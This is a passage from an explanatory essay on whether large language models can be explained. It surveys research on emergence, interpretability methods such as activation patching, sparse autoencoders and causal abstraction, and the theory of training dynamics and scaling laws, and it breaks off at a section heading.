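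In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) use "emergence" for something that makes a system easier to explain, which is almost the reverse of the third premise. In complexity science, they write, a system has emergent properties only if we can predict it from a few large-scale variables and ignore the small-scale details. For example, an engineer can design a water pipe using pressure and rate of flow, without tracking individual molecules.

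On one account, emergence can arise in two ways. In physics and chemistry, complex structure comes from many simple parts following simple rules. Brains, economies and language models take in structure from a complex environment, which for a language model is mostly text. Impressive behaviour alone doesn't show that a language model has emergent abilities, because training may have put those abilities there piece by piece. To show emergence, researchers would have to find the simpler variables inside the network.

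One candidate for emergence is OthelloGPT, a network that learned from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and appeared to form an internal model of the board. But another study described what it learned as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network used its board model. They consider the case for emergence in language models incomplete. If their definition of emergence is right, people who want explanations should worry more about a network without emergent properties than about one with them.

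### Sudden abilities

Much of the public argument over emergence concerned a narrower idea, abilities that small models lack and large ones have. Jason Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent in 2022. For example, Krakauer and colleagues report that accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

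Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps might come from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, its chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives this objection alongside the original claim.

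Scoring methods don't fully explain sudden jumps in capability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained from different random seeds and found that their results could split into two groups, one with the breakthrough and one without. The chance of a breakthrough changed gradually with model size, so the trend could look smooth or sudden depending on the seeds. This held even with continuous measures of error.

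Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model when its performance jumps. They studied small Pythia language models in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, using copies saved during training from ten random seeds per size. In one task, the model was given the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. All the models with 160 million weights or more learned to do this, though at different points in training, while some of the smaller ones never did. In the models that learned it, the probability of the right answer jumped between one saved copy and the next.

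The cause was in the attention heads, components that let a model draw on earlier parts of the text. A head's attention pattern is the weight it gives to each earlier position. Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns from the copy of the model just after the jump and imposed them on the copy just before it, one head at a time. Imposing the 16 patterns with the largest effects together recovered most of the missing performance. One important head attended to the previous item and another found the item to copy, and the model needed both.

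They also trained small networks on an artificial task in which each output depended on 3 of 16 inputs. These networks normally learned in sudden jumps too. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right inputs, the networks learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

Nobody could have predicted when a given Pythia model would learn to continue the list, but the researchers could find out afterwards what had changed and test it by intervention. The models were small and the tasks simple, and choosing the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt probably makes the result look stronger than it is. The experiment also does not explain why training led to early success with one seed and no success with another.

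### A cause, a shortcut and a short description

A person who can't explain a system may not know its cause, or may lack a shortcut to the outcome or a description short enough to hold in mind. Any one of these can be missing when the other two are present. With the goblins in OpenAI's models, only the cause was unknown at first. In rule 30, each row causes the next and the rule fits in a sentence, but there may be no shortcut to the millionth row. With Hillis's sorting programs, we know at once that the numbers will come out in order and can trace every step that puts them there, but we have no short description of how the programs work.

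The third premise shows at most that there is no shortcut to predicting what a system will do. That is a serious problem for anyone who must decide whether a system is safe before it runs, but it doesn't stop people from finding causes afterwards. The lack of a short description is a bigger obstacle to explaining language models, but the arguments from emergence don't prove that none exists. Wolfram's pockets of reducibility and Krakauer and colleagues' large-scale variables would both provide one, if researchers can find them inside a trained network.

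## What interpretability can explain inside a trained network

The argument's fourth premise is Hillis's point that parts nobody designed have no functions to state. This is a problem for researchers who look for short descriptions of what is inside a network.

Biologists routinely describe the functions of parts that nobody designed. Kauffman and Roli defined a heart's function as what the heart does for the organism, which physiologists can find out by studying hearts. Similarly, a part of a network can have a function if it contributes in some regular way to what the whole network can do. Experiments are needed to find out whether the parts of a trained network do this.

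Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that causal explanations often still work for trained networks. Training gives components specialised roles that programmers usually don't anticipate, so researchers should study a complex network more like an organism than like a machine with a blueprint. Their example is CLIP, an image model from 2021 that matched pictures with text. If someone stuck a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary testing had not revealed this. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that responded both to a picture of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and let them predict similar ones.

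### What makes an explanation mechanistic

This way of explaining comes from philosophers of biology known as the new mechanists, including William Bechtel and Carl Craver. A mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that they produce the behaviour we want to explain. To find one, researchers break the behaviour into smaller jobs (decomposition) and work out which part does each job (localisation). They then recombine the parts to check that they produce the whole behaviour. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the jobs might be finding the state and recalling its capital.

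*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, sets four conditions for an explanation of this kind:

- It is about the network itself, and not the larger product with its prompts, tools and other software.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions.
- It follows the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
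- An experiment could show that it is false.

An explanation must also match the steps inside the network, which is harder than matching its answers. Two children may both say 7 × 8 is 56, one from memory and the other by adding seven eights. A description of the second child's method would predict the first child's answer but be wrong about how she got it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast mechanistic explanations with explanations based on purpose, such as "we have hearts in order to pump blood." A mechanistic explanation can still include functions, such as what the heart does within the circulation, without explaining why hearts exist.

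### Activation patching

To find out what a part does, researchers can swap its activity between two runs of the same network. This is activation patching. Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". The method then goes like this:

1. Run the model on a second sentence in which Juana gives the mango away, so that the answer is "Kristi", and save the activity of every component.
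2. Run the model on the original sentence, but replace the activity of one component with what it was in the other run.
3. Let the rest of the model compute as usual, and see whether the answer changes from "Juana" to "Kristi".
4. Repeat this for the other components.

If swapping one attention head changes the model's answer, that head carries information about who gave the mango to whom, and the model uses that information. Baherwani and colleagues used a similar method. They took attention patterns from a model that could continue a list and copied them into an earlier version that could not.

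Patching is an intervention, so it gives better evidence of causes than a correlation does, but it rests on assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list several, including that the chosen components cover all the routes by which the cause acts and that the swap doesn't activate a route the model normally leaves unused. They describe a failure in a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues. Changing the activity along the direction that seemed to carry a feature had the expected effect, but so did changing it along a direction at right angles to the first. The experiment therefore didn't show which direction the model normally relies on.

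Backups cause the opposite problem, because patching the heads one at a time can miss both a head and its backup.

### Sparse autoencoders

Patching requires researchers to choose how to divide the network into parts, and neurons are often a bad choice. A neuron in a language model may respond to several unrelated things, and a concept may involve many neurons. Hillis's point holds up fairly well for such a neuron, because nobody can name one job that it does. Other parts of the network may still have jobs, just as a body has organs with functions even though a biologist who divided it into one-centimetre cubes would struggle to say what each cube was for.

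To find better parts for explaining a model, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to describe the activity in one layer as a sum of a few features chosen from a long list. Each feature is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across the layer's neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activity (3, 4), and the autoencoder's list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could represent the activity as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. If it can use only one direction at a time, it will use the third.

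Researchers train the autoencoder on the model's activity as it processes a large amount of text. Gradient descent adjusts the list of directions so that the reconstructed activity comes close to the original while only a few features are active at once. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label such as "legal language". To test the label, they can strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the model's output changes accordingly.

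Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that a model stores its concepts as directions and uses few of them at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people who think of the method as purely data-driven have therefore already adopted a theory about the network. The theory may be a good one, but the autoencoder will produce a list of features whether or not the theory is true.

### Attribution graphs

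Features show what a model represents at one point, but an explanation also has to cover how one feature leads to another. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues used on the Dallas question, trace these connections for one prompt at a time.

Researchers train a replacement for some of the model's internal calculations that does roughly the same work using features people can read. They then run a prompt and record which features are active. For that prompt, they hold fixed each attention head's weights on the earlier tokens, so that one feature's effect on another is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", it contributes 3. If the only other contribution is 1, directly from "Dallas", three-quarters of the total comes through "Texas".

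Researchers draw the features' contributions as arrows in a graph, remove the weakest and group similar features together. Anything the replacement model fails to reproduce stays in the graph as an unexplained error. They then change some of the features in the original model to see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues also used the method to study how a model adds 36 and 59. One route through the model estimated the size of the answer, another computed that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. Nobody designed these routes, but we can say what each contributes. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

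Attribution graphs hold each head's attention fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

### Causal abstraction

A simple high-level model, such as a proposed algorithm, is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the model match interventions on the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this relation to define what it means for a network, or a brain, to carry out a computation.

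An interchange intervention is activation patching in which a proposed algorithm is used to predict the output. For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The proposed algorithm computes a + b first and then adds c, and we think we have found the internal state that holds a + b. To test this, we run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and save that state, which should hold 9. We then run the network on 1, 2 and 3 and replace its own state with the saved one. The normal output is 6. If the state carries a + b, the swap changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12.

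An output of 12 shows that the state doesn't store a alone, since that would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. But it doesn't show that the state stores a + b. If the state stored b + c, the saved value would be 11, and the network would add a = 1 and also output 12. Storing a + c would give 12 too. To distinguish a + b from these alternatives, we need other inputs. If we put the saved state into a run on 1, 2 and 10, a network that stores a + b outputs 19, while one that stores b + c or a + c outputs 12. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's, a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

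The state may be spread over several neurons. Suppose a network keeps two quantities, p and q, in two neurons that hold p + q and p − q. When p is 3 and q is 1, the neurons hold 4 and 2. Neither value equals p, but half their sum does. To change p to 5 without changing q, we have to set the neurons to 6 and 4. The proposed algorithm therefore needs a map between its variables and the network's neurons.

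Geiger and colleagues discuss a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In earlier experiments, researchers trained a network on this task and found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's steps. The researchers found the steps after they rotated the space of neuron activity, which is similar to taking half the sum above.

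A part found in this way can also misrepresent the input, as a representation should be able to do. If two faces are the same but we set the network's "same faces" variable to "different", the network gives the answer that would be right for different faces. We can then explain the wrong answer by that variable's false value.

### What remains out of reach

Interpretability methods have identified what some parts of language models do, but nobody has used them to explain a whole model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what we know about how they do it, and warns that this gap may widen as models grow.

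The open problems listed in the survey include incomplete explanations, scaling up the methods, and generalizing findings from some inputs to others. Another is whether methods developed for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, will work on other architectures. Sparse autoencoders also have faults: some of their features never become active, others duplicate one another, and a feature may split into narrower ones.

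Barez and colleagues also warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can give people false confidence in a model. This risk is greater if a wrong explanation can pass the same tests as a right one, and recent experiments suggest that it often can.

### Several explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks so small that a computer could list a large share of their possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

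There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler operations. One method checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

The researchers tried two common strategies for explaining a network with six hidden neurons that computes XOR. They first looked for circuits by deleting neurons and connections and checking whether what remained still computed XOR, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logical operations that fitted their activity, and found an average of 535.8 consistent labellings per circuit, or over 45,000 explanations in total.

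One neuron can have several labels that each fit everything it does. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count any activity above 0.2 as "on", but AND if we count only activity above 0.7.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and uses interchange interventions to look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested just two algorithms for XOR and found both, in a total of 159 places, all with perfect scores.

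As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, although they counted only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. The number fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, but there was no clear further drop beyond four functions. Larger networks that do many jobs may therefore have fewer alternative explanations than their size suggests, but nobody has shown this. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

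These counts don't all show the same kind of ambiguity. The neuron with activity 0, 0.4 and 1 tracks how many inputs are 1. AND and OR both leave out part of this, so some of the 535.8 labellings compete only because the method allows only yes-or-no labels. The 85 circuits, however, can each compute XOR alone, and this can be true of all of them at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls such cases overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce the same behaviour, as with the backup genes described earlier. It is therefore correct to say that one of these circuits is sufficient, but too strong to say that it is the mechanism.

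The number of explanations depends a good deal on how precisely we ask the question, and a more precise question can have a unique answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in sentences like the one about the mango. They studied GPT-2 small, an old language model with 144 heads, and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seeds. In each of those five, exactly one pair of heads was enough to pass the chosen threshold, while GPT-2 small needed three heads. A stricter threshold raised the number to three in some of the five models.

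### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. The scanner had measured many thousands of spots, and a few matched by chance. With 1,000 tests and a 5% threshold, we would expect about 50 false discoveries.

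*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, using random numbers as its weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's activity) could identify positive reviews better than chance.

The correlations came from testing too many things at once, and a standard statistical correction removes them. The probe succeeded because a random network scrambles its input but still responds differently to different words, and a classifier can learn to use those differences. The probe therefore shows that information about the review is present in the network, but not that the network represents the concept of a positive review or uses the information.

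Interventions test whether a network uses the information it carries. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that these tests work only if we limit how complicated the map between a proposed algorithm and the network can be. They prove that without such a limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task.

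The most important assumption is that different inputs always leave the network in different internal states. Each state then identifies its input, so an unlimited map can assign to it whatever value the algorithm would have at that step. Each layer must also have, for every possible output, some state that produces it, so that the map can always use a state that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The map itself can then supply the algorithm, just as a long enough codebook can decode any list of numbers into *Hamlet* because the codebook contains the play.

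Geiger and colleagues give a small example of a suspicious map. In a circuit for the task with two pairs, one part checks whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part checks the second pair, but we can work out whether it matches from the outputs of those two parts. A map can therefore appear to locate a variable for the second pair in the circuit. They ask whether we would want to say that this circuit carries out the step-by-step algorithm.

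Sutter and colleagues also tested whether computers can find such maps in practice. They used sentences like the one about the mango and an algorithm whose single internal variable records the order of the names. With a powerful map, language models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of interchange interventions, even though they could not do the task at all.

The theorem is weaker than this result suggests. It proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work on new ones. In another experiment, an algorithm that copied part of its input never scored much above 50%, whichever map they used. They attribute the low scores to the limited size of their map, because the copied information did seem to be in the network. The algorithm for the names may have been easy to match because it has only one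 yes-or-no variable, which a powerful map can probably compute on its own.

The researchers also followed a model with 410 million weights through its training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A more restricted linear map, which can only rotate the space of neuron activity, scored well only as the model learned, so its score reflected something about the model. The powerful map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before the model had begun to learn the task, which shows that its score came mostly from the map itself.

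This is a good reason to prefer linear maps, but it doesn't prove that networks store everything linearly. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can learn to store an item's identity in the direction of their activity and the item's position in the size of that activity. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a large trained language model that was stored non-linearly in this sense, though researchers who use only linear maps would be unlikely to find one. Linear maps may miss part of the network's computation, but if we allow non-linear maps, we have no principled way to decide how much computation the map itself should be allowed to do. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

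As a precaution, researchers can run the whole method on the same network with random weights and count only findings that exceed this baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this, along with comparisons to partly trained copies. Anyone with a copy of the network can run the random-weights test in minutes, whereas a neuroscientist can't randomise the connections in a volunteer's brain to test her method.

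### Features that depend on the random seed

Sparse autoencoders start training from random numbers too, so two of them may describe the same model differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the activity of one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features and could use 64 at a time.

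The researchers counted two features as the same if their directions were within about 45 degrees of each other. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another autoencoder, but most features were not close to that average. Many appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none.

The unstable features were active about 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. To make up for this difference in frequency, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstructed activity and the model's next-word predictions.

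The unstable features weren't simply noise either, because together they covered much the same region of the space of activity from run to run, even though the individual directions changed. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same field, one measuring distances north and east and the other measuring along and across a slanting road. Their measurements would differ, but they would agree about where everything was. If autoencoders divide up part of the activity in this way, the region is a property of the model, but the axes used to describe it depend on the autoencoder.

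All 96 autoencoders had lists of the same length, so agreement between seeds doesn't show whether the same features would appear in a longer or shorter list. Lin and Liu report a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues that compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, and features in the larger one could often be broken down into combinations of features from the smaller. A feature that is stable across seeds is therefore not necessarily a basic unit of the model's computation.

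The network itself also depends on its random seed. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to say whether the number of 1s in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 learned the task perfectly, but ten carried the running answer in two neurons, nineteen needed three and one needed four. These differences are in the networks themselves, unlike those that come only from the autoencoder. A correct explanation of one network may therefore fail for another that behaves identically.

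### What an experiment can establish

He and colleagues also worked out how many experiments it takes to support a claim about a mechanism. Suppose we claim that some set of at most three heads carries the answer. There will be other possible mechanisms for which this is false. The difficulty depends on how different the results of our experiments would be if the nearest of these were the true one. They measure this difference as the average information per trial, D, and show that a reliable test needs at least

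log(1/α) / D

trials on average, where α is the chance we accept of asserting the claim when it is false. For a 5% chance, log(1/α) is about 3. If each trial provides 0.01 units of information, we need at least 300 trials. If D is zero, no number of trials will be enough.

D can be zero when we look only at behaviour. He and colleagues built two small networks that gave the same outputs for the same inputs after a set delay. One network's units fed back into one another, while the other network passed the signal along a chain. Recording one unit inside for about 17 trials was enough to give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network.

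They then applied the method to seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion weights. Before each test, they registered the claim and how many interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, and 89% of those took a number of interventions within the predicted range. So researchers can establish definite claims about the insides of fairly large models with known error rates. But a certificate supports only the specific claim tested. For example, certifying that three heads are enough to carry the answer doesn't show what else those heads do, or whether other heads would also be enough.

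Many papers in the field leave such limits unstated. Lin and Liu checked 30 interpretability papers for a section setting out the assumptions behind their causal claims and found none. They judged most of these papers by their titles and abstracts, so they could easily have missed assumptions stated further in. But when they looked more closely at ten papers, none had such a section either, though six discussed some of their assumptions in passing.

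### One true mechanism or a useful model

Researchers have responded to these results in two ways. Realists think there is a fact about how a network produces its answers, so when several explanations seem to fit, researchers should test them more strictly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this view and hold that an explanation is better the more closely it matches the network's own intermediate steps at every layer. A realist can rule out many of the XOR explanations by requiring them to account for the neurons' exact activity and for the parts of the network they leave out.

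Realists also need the true mechanism to be something people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It will often be false if Wolfram is right that training mostly finds complicated computations with no visible plan. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations didn't leave a single candidate in their networks, and they doubt that we should reject a mechanism because it has one more neuron than an entirely different one.

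Pragmatists judge an explanation by how well it serves its purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network that should answer a stated set of questions with a stated accuracy. Two different stand-ins can both be good, just as Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the same motions in different terms. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets engineers predict and control a model, even if another would do equally well.

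The pragmatists seem right that no single description is best for every purpose, and realists can accept this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves hold that we can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision. But pragmatists still depend on facts about the network that are true regardless of anyone's purposes. If a swap changes the output to 12, a stand-in that predicts 19 is wrong.

Neither view supports the premise that undesigned parts have no functions. Hillis was right that some parts have no single specific purpose. The XOR neuron fits two labels equally well, and a head with a backup shares its function with another head. But the two routes that the language model uses to add 36 and 59 have different, testable functions, and so do the pairs of heads that carry a name through a sentence.

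Having several explanations matters more for some purposes than for others. An engineer who wants to stop a model from making a certain mistake needs a change that works on new prompts, and doesn't mind if a different change would have worked too. An auditor who has to rule out a hidden mechanism has a harder task, because she may find a harmless circuit that accounts for everything the model did in her tests, and there could still be another one that none of the tests set off.

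## Explaining a network by how it was trained

An auditor who can't rule out a hidden mechanism by testing a finished network can ask how training would have produced one. Training sets a network's weights, so it is an obvious place to look for the causes of what the network does.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that training is unusually open to scientific explanation. Its ingredients are an architecture, a set of data, a loss to reduce and a rule for updating the weights from their random starting values. Developers write the update rule, so nobody has to infer the "equations of motion" from observation, as astronomers did for the planets. Developers can also record every weight and every error at every step. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of explaining training to complexity rather than opacity, because hundreds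 of billions of weights affect one another and the data are complicated too.

This is nearly the opposite of the argument's second premise. The weights change, but an explicit rule changes them, so training has the form of a Newtonian explanation if we count the weights as the state. Stein and Raidl call the process that produces a network's weights opaque, but the disagreement is partly about words. They mean that people cannot follow the process, and Simon and colleagues agree that our understanding of it is still primitive.

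The source of the training text is less explicit than the other ingredients. A developer has the text but no equation for the process that produced it, which is mostly people writing for their own reasons.

### The evidence for a theory of training

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", after the branches of physics that describe how forces move objects. They offer five kinds of evidence that it is emerging.

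Some simplified networks have training that mathematicians can solve exactly. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies and adds, with no further function applied to the result. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by a × b. Suppose one such pair has to learn to multiply by 3 and another pair has to learn to multiply by 1, and all four weights start at 0.01. If training takes very small steps, the equations give the share of each target that the network has learned by a given time:

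| Time | Target of 3 | Target of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 4% |
| 4 | 100% | 23% |
| 5 | 100% | 69% |
| 6 | 100% | 94% |

The network learns the stronger pattern first and quite suddenly, then the weaker one. This happens because, in the update rule, the slope for each of a and b is proportional to the other, so neither can grow much while both are tiny.

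Other evidence comes from treating a very large network as infinite, much as physicists derive the gas law by imagining infinitely many particles. Researchers using this approach found two ways that networks learn. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the error still fell, but the weights hardly moved. The multiplier therefore determined whether the network formed new features or used the random ones it started with.

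The remaining evidence is more practical. Simple laws describe some large-scale measurements of training, such as the final loss. Researchers have also worked out how certain settings should change with the size of the network. The best step size normally shrinks as a network gets wider, but it stays almost constant if developers rescale the weights and updates in the right way. They can then tune the step size on a small network and use the same value for a big one. Networks with different designs also often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures, which suggests that an explanation of one might apply to others.

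These five kinds of evidence differ in strength. The exact solutions are for networks much simpler than any in use. The rule for carrying over step sizes works on real networks, but the theory behind it assumes infinite width and does not fully explain why the rule works so well at ordinary widths. How similar two networks look inside depends partly on how researchers measure similarity.

### A limit on curvature

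We can work out one of the simple laws by hand. Suppose the loss is ½λw², where w is the only weight. The curvature λ measures how sharply the loss bends upwards on either side of its lowest point at w = 0. The slope is λw, so a training step with step size η changes w to w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

With a step size of 0.1 and w starting at 1, the curvature decides what happens:

- At a curvature of 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5. It goes 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and settles at the bottom.
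- At a curvature of 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5. It goes 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 and flies off.
- At a curvature of 20, each step multiplies w by −1, so it jumps between 1 and −1 forever.

The limit is 2/η, here 20. Above it, every step overshoots the bottom by more than the last.

A real network has a different curvature in each direction that its weights can move. Researchers call the largest of these the sharpness. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the sharpness kept rising until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value for most of the remaining training. They found this in networks with several architectures, including a small transformer trained on text. Their results contradict traditional theory, which suggested that training succeeds because the sharpness stays safely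 below 2/η.

In one of the runs, the step size was 0.01, so the limit on sharpness was 200. When the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, as the one-weight example predicts, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But the loss kept falling over the long term, though unevenly.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether the limit was holding the sharpness down by intervening on it. They let a network reach the limit of 200 and then cut the step size, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness started rising at once and stopped only at the new limit.

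Developers could avoid the edge by taking tiny steps, but training would be much slower. If one standard image network never reached the edge, its sharpness would climb from about 6 to 2,228, so the step size would have to be below 0.0009 and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, which brought it to the edge, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

### Why the swings die down

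The one-weight example can't explain why training doesn't diverge, because its curvature never changes. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier explanation by Damian and others, in which the swinging itself reduces the curvature.

A loss with two weights, x and y, shows how this happens. If the loss is ½yx², then y is the curvature in the direction of x. The slope in the direction of y is ½x², which is positive whether x is positive or negative, so every swing in x pushes y down. Suppose the step size is 0.1, y starts at 21, just over the limit of 20, and x starts at 1. The swings grow for ten steps, from 1 to about 1.82. By then y has dropped to 19.9, and the swings begin to shrink.

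In a real network, another effect keeps pushing the sharpness back up, so the two balance near the limit. Cohen and colleagues averaged out the swings and derived an equation for the resulting smooth path. For several kinds of network, the equation accurately predicted the smoothed loss over long stretches of training. Similarly, weather is too chaotic for anyone to forecast the temperature on a given day next July, but anyone can forecast that July will be warmer than January.

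Nobody has fully explained why sharpness tends to rise. Mathematicians have proved that it does in deep linear networks, but they haven't proved it for realistic ones.

### Whether language models train at the edge

The 2021 result holds strictly only when each training step uses all the training data. Developers train language models on a small random batch at each step, and every batch has its own loss surface. The sharpness for the whole dataset then need not settle near 2/η, according to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), which ties stability to how curvature varies across batches.

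The usual training algorithm for language models, Adam, changes the limit as well. It gives each weight its own effective step size and carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the limit as

(2/η) × (1 + β)/(1 − β),

where β is the share carried over. If β is 0.9, a common choice, the limit is 19 times higher than without it. It applies to a rescaled sharpness that takes the separate step sizes into account, so the ordinary sharpness can keep climbing.

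Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested this in language models with 43 to 787 million weights. They took over 3,000 saved copies from more than 100 training runs and simulated further training from each one on a simplified loss surface with constant curvature, using step sizes close to the real one. In one example, the simulated training was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real step size but diverged at 1.2 times, so the model was close to the edge of stability.

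This was common but not universal. Models left the edge when developers cut the step size far enough, as they usually do late in training. Models trained on small batches did not reach it. Cai and colleagues also found that the simplified surface always curved downwards in some directions, as a saddle does. Training on such a surface diverges at any step size, so they had to correct for the downward curvature before they could look for the edge.

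In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) disagree about small batches. They varied the batch size as well as the step size in a model with 150 million weights, and concluded that small-batch training has its own edge, caused by the randomness of the batches. Both groups find the edge when batches are large, but they used different simplified surfaces, so part of the dispute may be about what to count as the edge.

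Meterez and colleagues also measured how long a simplified surface stays accurate. A tenth of the way through training, it predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most the next 0.3% of the run. Nine-tenths of the way through, it did so for at least the next 8.4%. Physicists would naturally try this approximation first, but it works well only late in training and hardly at all early on, when a network is changing fastest.

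### Scaling laws as explanations

The best-known law of training is that, within one family of architectures, a model's final loss follows a power law in its size, in the amount of data and in the amount of computation. For example, if the loss is proportional to the size raised to the power −0.1, making a model ten times larger reduces its loss to 79% of the original, and making it a hundred times larger reduces it to 63%.

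Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a scaling law may summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism. The law can still explain something by Woodward's standard, because a developer can train a larger model and see whether the loss changes as the law predicted. When it does, the law helps to explain why one model has a lower loss than another, as Boyle's law explained the pressure of a squeezed gas long before anyone could derive it from molecules.

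It does not explain why the exponent is −0.1 and not −0.2. Researchers have proposed several sources for these exponents, including how common and rare patterns are distributed in the data. The architecture and training algorithm may also matter. A successful theory would predict the exponents before anyone trains the models. Simon and colleagues report that no theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings, and list it among their open problems. For now, developers find the exponents by training small models and fitting a curve.

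### Sudden circuits and leftovers

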